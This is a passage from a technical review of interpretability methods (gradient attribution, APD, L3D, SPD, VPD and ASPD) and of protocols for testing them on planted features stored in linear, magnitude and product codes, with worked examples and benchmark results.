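The same weight gets a correct score on smaller inputs. At x = 0.25, f is 0.5 and the slope with respect to w is 0.25, so the attribution is 0.5, which equals the effect of removing w. APD could therefore learn the right component from inputs below 0.5 and then classify it as unused on inputs above 0.5, where removing it has the largest effect.

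L3D has the same problem. The gradient it reconstructs is

∇D = Σₒ ∂D/∂fₒ × ∇fₒ,

where all the gradients are with respect to the weights. The reference output affects only the factor ∂D/∂fₒ. If the slope of every output with respect to a weight is zero, that weight's entry in ∇D is zero for every reference. Chrisman and colleagues hope that random references will average out the effects of an uneven loss landscape, but this can't help where the output itself is flat.

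They acknowledge that their method depends on local gradients being a good guide to larger changes, which may not be true for every circuit. They suspect this assumption often holds because large models have more weights than they need, so a different training method could produce networks where it fails.

### A component that spans layers gets too high a score

Gradient scores can also overstate the effect of a component, even when there are no flat regions. Let f = w₂w₁x, and suppose one component contains both weights. The slope with respect to w₁ is w₂x, and the slope with respect to w₂ is w₁x. Multiplying each slope by its weight and adding the results gives

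w₂x × w₁ + w₁x × w₂ = 2w₂w₁x.

Removing the component changes f by only w₂w₁x, half the estimate, because the sum counts the same change twice, as it does for the product of two activations. With w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and x = 1, the estimate is 12 and the actual change is 6.

Adding the second-order term from the previous section gives the exact effect in this example. If a component contains all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases, its gradient score is L times its true effect.

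The error can change which components APD selects, because APD ranks them by score. Suppose component A spans two layers in this way and has a true effect of 0.6, while component B lies in one layer and has a true effect of 1. Their scores are 1.2 and 1, so APD selects A if it can keep only one. In APD's tests on networks with one hidden layer, each expected component used weights on both sides of that layer. Overestimating all their scores similarly would mostly preserve their order, so those tests don't show how APD ranks components that span different numbers of layers.

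In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) argue that APD's gradient scores often approximate causal importance poorly. Their method instead uses trained predictions of how far each component can be ablated. They also note that each APD component takes as much memory as the whole network, so splitting a network of a billion weights into 100 components means storing 100 billion numbers. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends their method rather than APD or L3D, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also uses ablation.

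### Finding the weights that read a nonlinear code

A feature can have a nonlinear code and still be easy to detect through the weights that read it. In the magnitude code from the first section, h is 1 or −1 when a text mentions a country and 0 when it does not. Let the output be

M = ReLU(w₁h) + ReLU(−w₂h),

with both weights equal to 1. A weight's score here is the slope with respect to the weight, multiplied by the weight.

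| h | Mentions a country | M | Slope with respect to h | Score of w₁ | Score of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe on h fails, and the slope with respect to h averages zero over the texts that mention a country. The weight scores don't cancel, because each one multiplies the slope by the value of h, and the two change sign together. Every score in the table also equals the effect of setting that weight to zero.

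But each weight is active on only half the texts that mention a country, so neither corresponds to "mentions a country" by itself. Only one of the two is needed for any given text, so APD's losses would favour two separate components. L3D would also need two subnetworks, because the gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) points along (1, 0) when w₁ is active and (0, 1) when w₂ is. The best single direction lies halfway between them and leaves a reconstruction error of 71%.

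An analyst therefore has to work out which components together compute a feature. Braun and colleagues describe components as steps in the network's algorithm rather than as representations of input properties. They suggest defining a feature as a property that activates a particular mechanism, but under that definition this network has one feature for h = 1 and another for h = −1.

Labels based on the highest-scoring texts can also mislead. In the idealised version of BlueDot's network, the country output is 2 − |u|, where u is positive for texts that mention food. This equals 2 − ReLU(w₁u) − ReLU(−w₂u), again with both weights equal to 1. The size of w₁'s score is 3 on texts that mention food but no country, 1 on texts that mention both and 0 on texts without food. Judging by its highest-scoring texts, w₁ seems to detect food in the absence of a country, but its term just computes the distance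 of u from zero when u is positive.

The gradient method detects the weights in these examples because the output has a clear slope with respect to them wherever they are active. If the magnitude code fed into the function 1 − ReLU(1 − M), with weights of 2 instead of 1, M would be 2 for texts that mention a country. The output would be flat there, so both weights would score zero on every text. The method would also miss a linear code followed by the same function, as the example with w = 2 showed.

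### What the experiments cover

Of the experiments in the two papers, L3D's squares network comes closest to testing this case. The network should give the same output for 0.5 and −0.5, so it has to respond to the size of each input regardless of sign, as it would for a magnitude code. The slope of x² averages zero over inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, so a signed average of input gradients would miss the dependence. L3D found a subnetwork for every input because it uses each sample's gradient separately.

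The result is encouraging, but the researchers chose the code and put it in the network's input. This result doesn't show that L3D can find the weights that read a nonlinear code the network has learned in a hidden layer.

APD's main tests used linear inputs and simple ReLU functions. Braun and colleagues also built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions of x, each switched on by its own yes/no input. APD separated the functions approximately, but the researchers describe that run as cherry-picked, and small changes to the settings changed the result a lot. Each function had its own neurons rather than sharing them with the others. The researchers left multidimensional features, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week, to future work.

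Chrisman and colleagues applied L3D to one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories and to one block of an image classifier, using 100 subnetworks for each. The reconstruction errors were 40% and 23%, respectively. Many of the language model's subnetworks seemed interpretable, including one most active where "Once upon" comes before "a". Nobody knows the full set of mechanisms in either block, so we can't tell from these results how many the method missed.

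Neither paper tests a trained network with a hidden layer known to store a feature in a magnitude, product or angular code. BlueDot's practice model would be a suitable test because its solvers have described how it stores "country" and shown by intervention that it uses the feature.

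## Attributing an output to parts of the weights by ablation

Removing parts of the weights and rerunning the network avoids the errors of gradient scores, but even twenty parts give about a million combinations to test. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, instead removes random amounts of many parts at once throughout training.

### Why SPD dropped gradient attributions

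APD's gradient scores decide which components training adjusts on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that systematic errors in the scores therefore bias the whole decomposition, and that this matters because only a very small fraction of possible decompositions are correct. Training also doesn't correct a component that APD wrongly leaves out.

SPD still trains by gradient descent, but it computes the gradients in networks with parts missing. This matters for the previous section's flat function, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − wx), with w = 2 and x = 1, where APD attributes none of the output to the weight. If we multiply w by a random number m between 0 and 1, f equals 2m when m is below ½ and 1 otherwise. The output is therefore too low in half the runs, which shows that the network needs the weight.

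### Subcomponents, importances and masks

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, describing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while describing an APD component takes 2.4 million for that matrix alone. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can separate mechanisms that share neurons.

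On each input, every subcomponent has an importance g between 0 and 1, which a small neural network predicts. SPD draws a random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, and multiplies the subcomponent by the mask

m = g + (1 − g)r.

When g = 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. When g = 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. When g = 0.95, the mask removes at most 5% of the subcomponent.

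Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictors together to reduce three kinds of loss:

- **Faithfulness:** as in APD, the subcomponents must add up to the original weights.
- **Reconstruction:** the network with masked weights must give the same output as the original. SPD computes this loss once with masks on all the matrices, and again with masks on one matrix at a time.
- **Importance:** the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents should be small. The exponent p was 1 or 2 in the experiments.

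The reconstruction loss keeps g high for the parts that the output depends on, and the importance loss lowers it for the rest. In the flat example, the output is correct whenever m is at least ½, so g can fall to about ½. An importance of ½ therefore means that the output stays correct with half of the weight removed, not that the weight accounts for half of the output.

Random masks also rule out the unrelated specialist networks described in the last section, because a specialist with an importance of 0 would still be partly switched on in most runs and distort the output.

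### SPD and APD on the same toy models

On the toy models of superposition, SPD recovered the true columns of the weight matrix more accurately than APD.

| Network | Cosine similarity, APD | Cosine similarity, SPD | Relative length, APD | Relative length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |

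APD's components were too short because its simplicity loss shrinks them. SPD doesn't need that loss because its subcomponents have rank one by construction. Bushnaq and colleagues also inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of both networks. APD failed on these networks, but SPD still found the right columns and used only two subcomponents for the two-dimensional identity matrix, the fewest possible.

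APD and SPD give different results for the network that seems to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split its first weight matrix into 100 parts, one per function. APD also split the second matrix into about 100 parts, whereas SPD split it into 50 subcomponents. Nearly all of these are important on every input, so they form a single operation. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't know in advance which answer to expect, but they think SPD's is correct and that APD's came from a poor choice of k.

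Weighting the importance loss more heavily also changed SPD's answer, making it split the second matrix into roughly one part per function. SPD's implementation had allowed masks to fall below zero, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that most of this splitting disappears when they cannot. Since Bhagat and colleagues dispute what this network computes, the superposition models are the better evidence for SPD.

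SPD also found one part per function when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, whereas APD had struggled with more than two. But the results varied with the random starting point, and the researchers could group subcomponents from different layers only because they already knew the functions.

### Why random masks can pass a wrong decomposition

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, from November 2025, applied SPD to transformers. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, it identified induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task. It also decomposed one layer of GPT-2 small. But no application of SPD had yet measured how a decomposition performs under the worst possible masks rather than typical ones.

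Random masks can change the output far less than a deliberately chosen mask. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and 50 of them add 0.1 each to the output while the other 50 subtract 0.1 each. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Keeping the first 50 and removing the others changes it by 5. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, so the reconstruction loss would stay low.

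adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which the same paper introduced in April 2026, searches for such combinations. It starts from some choice of r for every subcomponent and repeatedly adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the masked output differ more from the original. Training then reduces the error under these adversarial masks as well as under random ones. When the researchers trained without adversarial masks, the search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

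An unrestricted search would also reject correct decompositions. In a network with superposition, unused mechanisms add small amounts of noise of either sign, so the search could keep the positive noise and remove the negative, as in the example above. When testing a decomposition, the researchers therefore require the search to use the same r for every text in a batch. Random noise differs from text to text, so a single r can't exploit it in all of them, but a single r can still exploit a flaw that recurs across texts.

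### When either of two parts is enough

Adversarial masks don't solve the problem of redundancy. Suppose two subcomponents in different matrices contribute a and b to the output f = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1. Removing either one leaves f at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. The derivatives of f with respect to a and b are also zero, so gradients and single ablations both miss these subcomponents.

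The table shows what happens under SPD's masks for four pairs of importances. The last two columns give the importance loss for two values of p.

| Importance of a and b | Output under the masks | Loss, p = 2 | Loss, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Always 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ and ½ | Always 1 | 0.5 | 1.52 |
| 0 and 0 | Below 1 in half the runs | 0 | 0 |

Giving both parts an importance of 0 changes the output half the time, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 with probability ½. Random masking therefore shows that the network needs at least one of the parts, which ablating one part at a time can't show. But giving a an importance of 1 and b an importance of 0 always preserves the output, so SPD can report b as unimportant even though b is sufficient by itself. Adversarial masks don't prevent this, since no mask on b can lower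 f while a stays intact.

An even split has the lower loss when the exponent p is 2, but giving one part full importance and the other none has the lower loss when p is below 1. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, so by the end the loss is lower when only one of the two parts is reported, though it doesn't determine which one.

An analyst can remove a subcomponent with an importance of 0 as long as the important ones stay, but the network may still use it. Removing only a subcomponent with an importance of 1 may also leave the output unchanged, as Bushnaq and colleagues note for networks that compensate for damage. In this example, removing part a leaves f at 1. An analyst who wants to erase the behaviour has to remove both a and b, and can find b by removing a first and then testing the rest, much like the joint patching of activations described earlier.

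### What the importance function can recognise

In SPD, each subcomponent has its own importance function, which receives one number, the projection of the incoming activations onto the direction that the subcomponent reads. VPD instead uses a single transformer for all subcomponents. Its input is the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at every position in the text, including later ones. The transformer's published dimensions imply that it has about 540 million weights, compared with the 28 million weights it was trained to describe.

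An importance function can detect a magnitude code from a single number. In the last section's example, where the output is ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h), the two weights applied to h can form one subcomponent. Its importance function can learn to return 1 when h is 1 or −1 and 0 when h is 0, so the importance exactly matches the feature "mentions a country".

VPD would be more likely to split this subcomponent in two, because it has an extra loss that is higher for one subcomponent that is important half the time than for two that are each important a quarter of the time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains that some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether their projection was positive or negative. In the magnitude code, both signs belong to the same feature, but the loss would still be lower with one subcomponent for h = 1 and another for h = −1.

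A product code is harder to recognise, because a subcomponent that reads only one of the two factors, h₁ or h₂, gets no information about the feature. SPD's function could recognise the feature from the sum h₁ + h₂, which turns the product code into a magnitude code. This is impossible when the two factors are at different word positions or enter different matrices, because no single projection contains both.

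SPD's importance function can mark a subcomponent as needed when it isn't, because the function lacks some of the relevant information. Suppose the output is uv, where separate subcomponents supply u and v, and each value is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first subcomponent is needed only when both values are 1, which happens on a quarter of inputs. SPD's function for this subcomponent receives u but not v, so it has to assign high importance whenever u is 1 to keep the output correct. This happens on half of inputs, so half of its high importance values are wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues anticipate this problem and suggest giving the function information from the rest of the network. VPD's function receives both u and v and could avoid the error.

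Even a perfect importance function might not reveal the feature. If u and v are each 1 or −1, the output depends on both subcomponents for every input, so the correct importance of each is always 1. An analyst would learn that the network uses both subcomponents, but not what it computes with them. To recover the feature, the analyst has to multiply the two projections.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes each attention score to parts of the weights by writing it as a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents. Each term is the product of two projections and a weight that depends on the distance between the words. In the model the paper studies, one query subcomponent responds to forms of the verb "to be", and one key subcomponent responds to the word "it". Together they detect phrases such as "it is", which neither detects alone.

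### VPD on a small language model

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and feed-forward blocks, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the tables that convert words to activations and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents VPD started with, 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text.

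The table compares the decomposed model with the original. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the decomposed model's loss.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

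Removing every "unimportant" subcomponent does more damage than applying random masks, which keep half of these subcomponents' weight on average. The subcomponents therefore contribute something collectively, even if each matters little on a given text.

The decomposition held up only partly against adversarial masks. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. A model that gave every word in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential to the output. The researchers want more robustness but have no firm criterion for how much is enough. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the ablations that someone would realistically make.

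They also tested whether the subcomponents are useful for editing. They changed the direction that one subcomponent writes to, which made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, did the same with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons.

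### Comparison with transcoders and learned masks

A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate a feed-forward block. When the researchers replaced all four blocks, VPD increased the prediction loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on the output of each layer. When the researchers gave both methods the same training objectives, VPD no longer performed better overall, though its performance depended less on whether the test matched the training.

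VPD seems to avoid splitting features ever more finely. When it was given between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, whereas the number of active transcoder units grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

The paper also raises doubts about older methods that find a subnetwork by learning a mask over the weights. The subnetwork they find only has to work when exactly the masked weights are removed. Suppose two weights contribute 1 and −1 to the output. A learned mask can remove both without changing the output, but restoring either one changes it by 1. SPD and VPD would have to mark both as important, because they also test partial removals.

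The researchers think learned-mask subnetworks are very unlikely to pass such tests, but they don't report testing any. Their own experience with VPD gives the argument some support. They say it could easily achieve almost perfect reconstruction with only the important subcomponents if they trained it on that case, but that this wouldn't show it had captured more of the model's computation.

### The dispute over larger models

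*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) reports that VPD performs poorly on larger models. The paper compares VPD with its authors' own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which ties each subcomponent to a feature found in the activations and trains on the output of the matrix it decomposes rather than the output of the whole model.

The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models. In the first test, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one subcomponent and one that activated a different subcomponent. In the second test, the researchers removed the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature and measured how specific the change was to that feature, compared with removing random subcomponents.

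| Model | Odd text found, VPD | Odd text found, ASPD | Edit precision, VPD | Edit precision, ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Guessing would find the odd text 20% of the time, and random edits have a precision of 1. VPD's subcomponents were therefore close to uninterpretable on the two larger models, and removing them was no more precise than making random edits on any of the three. Cao and colleagues suggest that the training signal weakens as it passes back through all the later layers. But adding a loss at the matrix's own output raised VPD's scores on the larger models only to 25% and 24%, so the weakened signal explains little of the gap.

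VPD's settings may explain some of it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that the weight of the importance loss and the learning rates usually need the most tuning, but Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights for VPD on all three models. They trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion in the original work. Their importance function for the larger models had five blocks, less than half the depth of either model, while VPD's guidelines suggest at least half.

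Cao and colleagues tried some conditions more favourable to VPD. When they counted a subcomponent as active only if its importance exceeded 0.01 or 0.1, VPD stayed near chance on the larger models, although a threshold of 0.1 had greatly improved its scores in the original work. They also report that adjusting the importance loss automatically during training didn't change their conclusions.

Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its subcomponents to add up to the original weights, or the output to stay about the same whichever inactive subcomponents are removed. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because including them had mixed or negative effects on their measures, but those measures don't test for either property. Their results are good evidence that ASPD's subcomponents are easier to label and edit, but don't establish which method describes the network's computation more accurately.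 The evidence for VPD's accuracy comes from a single four-layer language model and some toy networks. The edits in GPT-2 small suggest that VPD's difficulties may begin well below a billion parameters.

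## How to compare methods on features stored in different codes

VPD and ASPD each do well on the measures their own developers chose. Comparisons between gradients, path methods and ablation have a similar weakness, because the results depend on how the tested networks store their features. If the code is linear and the output is a linear function of it, attribution patching, integrated gradients and ablation all give the same score, so the test can't rank them. If nonlinear layers follow a linear code, the scores can differ, but the ranking may change for a magnitude or product code.

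Scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. A plain gradient measures output per unit of activation, ablation measures a change in output, SPD gives an importance from 0 to 1, and a probe gives an accuracy. A score of 0.4 can be large on one scale and negligible on another. A fair comparison therefore checks whether each method reports the feature.

### A test protocol

The researcher plants a feature whose code and use are known, then counts how often each method reports it.

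1. Plant one feature in several codes. Take a single yes/no feature, such as "mentions a country", and build networks that store it at the same layer in a linear, a magnitude and a product code. Keep the texts and the size of the layer the same. One way to do this is to write the code into the layer by hand and train only the later layers to read it. Then check with probes that each network stores the feature in the intended code. Train many networks for each code, from different random starting points.

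2. Match the networks on accuracy and on the output change under exact intervention. To measure the change, switch all the units that carry the feature to their values from a matching text without it. Suppose this changes the output by 4 in the linear networks and by 1 in the magnitude networks. A method might then miss the magnitude-coded feature only because its effect is small. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant can equalise the changes.

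3. Add control networks. Some should learn a task that doesn't involve the feature, some should encode the feature without using it, and some should have random weights. Random weights expose methods that respond to the input and ignore the network. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, cite earlier studies in which integrated gradients and gradient times input gave the same image maps after researchers randomised the model or its training labels.

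4. Set each method's threshold for the same false-alarm rate. For example, record the highest score that a method gives to any unit in each of 200 control networks, and place the threshold so that 10 of the 200 exceed it. The method then raises a false alarm in 5% of control networks. Using the highest score matters because every extra unit is another chance of error. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that testing 512 interventions without correction inflates false positives. At a 5% error rate per test, 512 units with no effect would give about 26 false alarms.

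5. Equalise compute. Suppose the layer has 100 units and each method may use 990 passes, counting forward and backward passes equally. Attribution patching needs three passes per pair of texts, so it can average over 330 pairs. A ten-point path shared by all units needs 22 passes and can cover 45 pairs. Patching every unit separately needs 102 passes and can cover only nine.

6. Report a detection rate for each code. A method that detects 98% of linear codes and 5% of magnitude codes has the same average as one that detects 51.5% of both. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detection rate of 5% is no better than chance.

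Methods that involve randomness, such as SPD, need several runs on each network to separate the effect of the code from variation between runs.

### A worked example

Four small functions show how the ranking depends on the code. In each, the output M is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Code | Output | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | M = u | u = 1 | u = 0 |
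| Magnitude | M = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) | u = 1 or −1 | u = 0 |
| Product | M = uv | u = v = 1 | u = v = 0 |
| Flat region | M = 1 − ReLU(1 − u) | u = 2 | u = 0 |

The last row uses a linear code followed by a function that levels off, so it tests the effect of the later layers rather than that of the code.

The next table gives the size of the change each method reports when the researcher removes or adds the feature. The true change is 1 in every row. The gradient, second-order and path columns sum the scores of all units that carry the feature. Single ablation changes u alone, and joint ablation changes u and v together.

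| Code | Change | Gradient | Second-order | Path | Single ablation | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Remove | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | Add | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude | Remove | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magnitude | Add | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | Remove | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | Add | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat region | Remove | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
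| Flat region | Add | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A unit that the output doesn't depend on scores 0 under every method, so any threshold between 0 and 1 gives no false alarms. If half of the tests remove the feature and half add it, the detection rates are:

| Method | Linear | Magnitude | Product | Flat region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Second-order | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
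| Path | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single ablation | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Joint ablation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test with only the linear code would show a five-way tie. A test with only the product code would rank the second-order method above single ablation, and one with only the magnitude code would reverse that order. Results also depend on the direction of the change, because the gradient misses only the flat region when the researcher removes features but misses both the magnitude and product codes when the researcher adds them.

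Path methods and joint ablation tie for the highest detection rate here partly because the example is so small. To use joint ablation, the researcher must know that u and v belong together, which is trivial with two units and very hard with thousands. The path method takes more compute than the plain gradient because it computes the gradient at several points instead of one. Detection rates also don't measure errors in size, so the gradient gets full credit for the flat region in the "add" direction although its estimate is twice the true change.

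### How baselines and averages change the ranking

Suppose half of the texts have the feature, and the researcher removes it by setting each unit to its average activation. In the flat-region network, the average of u is 1, and the output there is still 1. Ablation therefore shows no effect and loses its advantage over the gradient on this code. The result for the magnitude code doesn't change, because its average is 0, the same value it has when the feature is absent. In the product network, joint ablation to the average of ½ lowers the output by ¾, from 1 to ¼.

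Path methods depend on the baseline too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) to explain how integrated gradients can give zero in a flat region. For an input of (0, 0) and a baseline of (−1, −1), the output is 0 along the whole path, so x₁ and x₂ both get a score of zero. With a baseline of (3, 3), the output falls from 4 to 0, and x₁ and x₂ each get a score of −2. A researcher who picked the first baseline would rate integrated gradients the same as the plain gradient, which is also zero at (0, 0).

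The averaging method can reverse a ranking. The next table shows plain gradients for three units over many texts. The last unit is unrelated to the planted feature and responds to other differences between texts.

| Unit | Slope on each text | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak linear code | 0.3 on every text | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Magnitude code | 1 on half, −1 on half | 0 | 1 |
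| Unrelated unit | 0.5 on half, −0.5 on half | 0 | 0.5 |

With thresholds just above the unrelated unit's score, the signed mean detects only the linear code and the absolute mean detects only the magnitude code. Neither average is better in general. A comparison should treat them as two methods, each with its own threshold.

### Rescaling checks for methods that use weights

Methods that score weights need one more check, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a unit contributes v × ReLU(wx) to the output. If we multiply the incoming weight w by 10 and the outgoing weight v by 0.1, the contribution becomes 0.1v × ReLU(10wx), which equals v × ReLU(wx) for every x. If the unit has a bias, we also have to multiply the bias by 10.

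With w = 2, v = 3 and x = 1, the scores change as follows:

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w and v | 2 and 3 | 20 and 0.3 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient with respect to w | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient with respect to v | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient times weight, for w | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient times weight, for v | 6 | 6 |

The gradient with respect to w is v × x when the unit is active, so it shrinks by the same factor as v. Multiplying the gradient by the weight cancels this shrinkage. The rescaling doesn't change the function the network computes, but it reverses the ranking of the two weights by plain gradient, moving v ahead of w.

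The weight-based methods described earlier give different results on this check. APD's attribution score passes if the components are rescaled along with the weights, because it multiplies each gradient by a component's weights. APD's faithfulness loss fails because it squares errors, so an error in w that becomes 10 times larger counts 100 times as much. L3D reconstructs the gradient itself, and in this example the gradient with respect to (w, v) changes from (3, 2) to (0.3, 20). Rescaling could therefore change which subnetworks L3D learns. Rescaling doesn't change the effect of an ablation, because removing half of w halves the unit's input either way.

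To run the check, a researcher rescales random units by random factors, confirms that the network's outputs haven't changed, and reruns the method. In a transformer, multiplying a head's queries by 10 and its keys by 0.1 also works if the model doesn't normalise either of them before taking their product.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, applied this kind of check to classifiers that take another network's weights as input. Each input network stored one picture as a function from coordinates to brightness, and the classifier had to name what the picture showed. The researchers shuffled the neurons and rescaled each one by a power of two between 1/16 and 16, which left the picture unchanged.

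The first test used 120 pictures of six shapes, so guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy, original weights | Accuracy, transformed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| The set of neurons, ignoring their order | 96.7% | 20.0% |
| Statistics, after normalising each neuron's scale | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| The set of neurons, after normalising | 95.0% | 95.0% |
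| The network's outputs at chosen points | 100% | 100% |

The first two classifiers had learned to rely on the scale of the weights, which is unrelated to the picture. The second ignored the order of the neurons by design and still failed, so a classifier can pass one kind of check and fail another.

Overall accuracy can change little even when many individual predictions change. Cha and colleagues also trained a classifier of handwritten digits on randomly transformed weights to make it more robust. Transforming the test weights then lowered its accuracy by only 10.5 points but changed 38% of its predictions. Some of the changes corrected wrong answers, which offset part of the loss. For one published classifier that reads internal activations, a different transformation that preserves the picture lowered accuracy on 10,000 photographs by only 0.2 points but changed 7.3% of the predictions.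 Researchers should therefore compare each network's results before and after rescaling, as well as the overall detection rates.

Passing the check isn't enough, because a method that always gives the same answer also passes. In another test by Cha and colleagues, a classifier given a complete, normalised description of each network's hidden layer and output weights recognised 38.7% of digits. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the researchers first used the same information to compute the network's outputs. These classifiers are trained models that read small networks, so their error rates don't carry over to gradient attribution. The check itself applies to any method that reads weights.

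### Planted features in images

Before 2025, most tests with planted features used image classifiers, where the researcher knows which pixels matter. In the BlockMNIST test of Shah and colleagues, every image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains an uninformative pattern. The classifiers reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the uninformative block left almost every prediction unchanged, but the gradients highlighted both blocks.

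The cause was that the digit's position varied from image to image. When the researchers always put the digit on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved, for a simplified dataset and a very wide network with one hidden layer, that a classifier with the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients at every position where the signal might appear. Such gradients show where a signal would matter but can't locate it in a particular image. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes didn't have this fault, so a ranking of methods can also depend on the networks' training.

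Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, varied the relation between pixels and class more widely. Their images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four squares, on a noisy background. They set four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T in one corner or an L in the opposite corner, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative:** the same figures, but scaling the background noise instead of adding to it.
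- **XOR:** both figures in every image, each either added or subtracted. The class depends on whether the two signs agree.
- **Shifted shapes:** a T or an L in a random position and orientation.

Two of these tasks match codes from the earlier sections. The XOR task is a product code, since the class is the sign of the T multiplied by the sign of the L. In the multiplicative task with white noise, pixels average zero both inside and outside the figure, so only the size of their values distinguishes the two, as in a magnitude code.

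Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on three types of classifier and found that none was best overall. Performance varied widely between tasks, and the spread was larger on the nonlinear tasks than on the linear one. On the XOR and shifted-shape tasks with smooth background noise, a simple edge filter that ignores the classifier beat nearly all the methods.

The results don't isolate the effect of the code, because the tasks also differed in how visible the figures were. The researchers adjusted visibility until the classifiers reached about 80% accuracy or more. On white noise, the figure made up 3% of the mix in the linear task, 10% in the XOR task and 57.5% in the shifted-shape task. Convolutional networks then reached 90% accuracy on the linear task and 100% on the other two. Clark and colleagues suggest keeping visibility the same across tasks instead, but then accuracy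 would differ, and neither approach equalises the effect on the output.

Their definition of a false alarm also differs from the protocol's. A classifier can use background pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it from the figure. Changing those pixels then changes the output, so a method that reports them describes the classifier correctly. Clark and colleagues count attribution to them as an error because the pixels by themselves have no statistical link to the class.

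Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. For example, a smiley emoji made it label images as bullfrogs. They inserted small pictures like this into one in 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. The four picture triggers worked on 92% to 98% of new images. They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with triggers, for two classifiers, and measured how well each attribution map matched the trigger's location.

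Only occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change in output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Four of them also change the input, and the fifth is the plain gradient, the only gradient method in the group.

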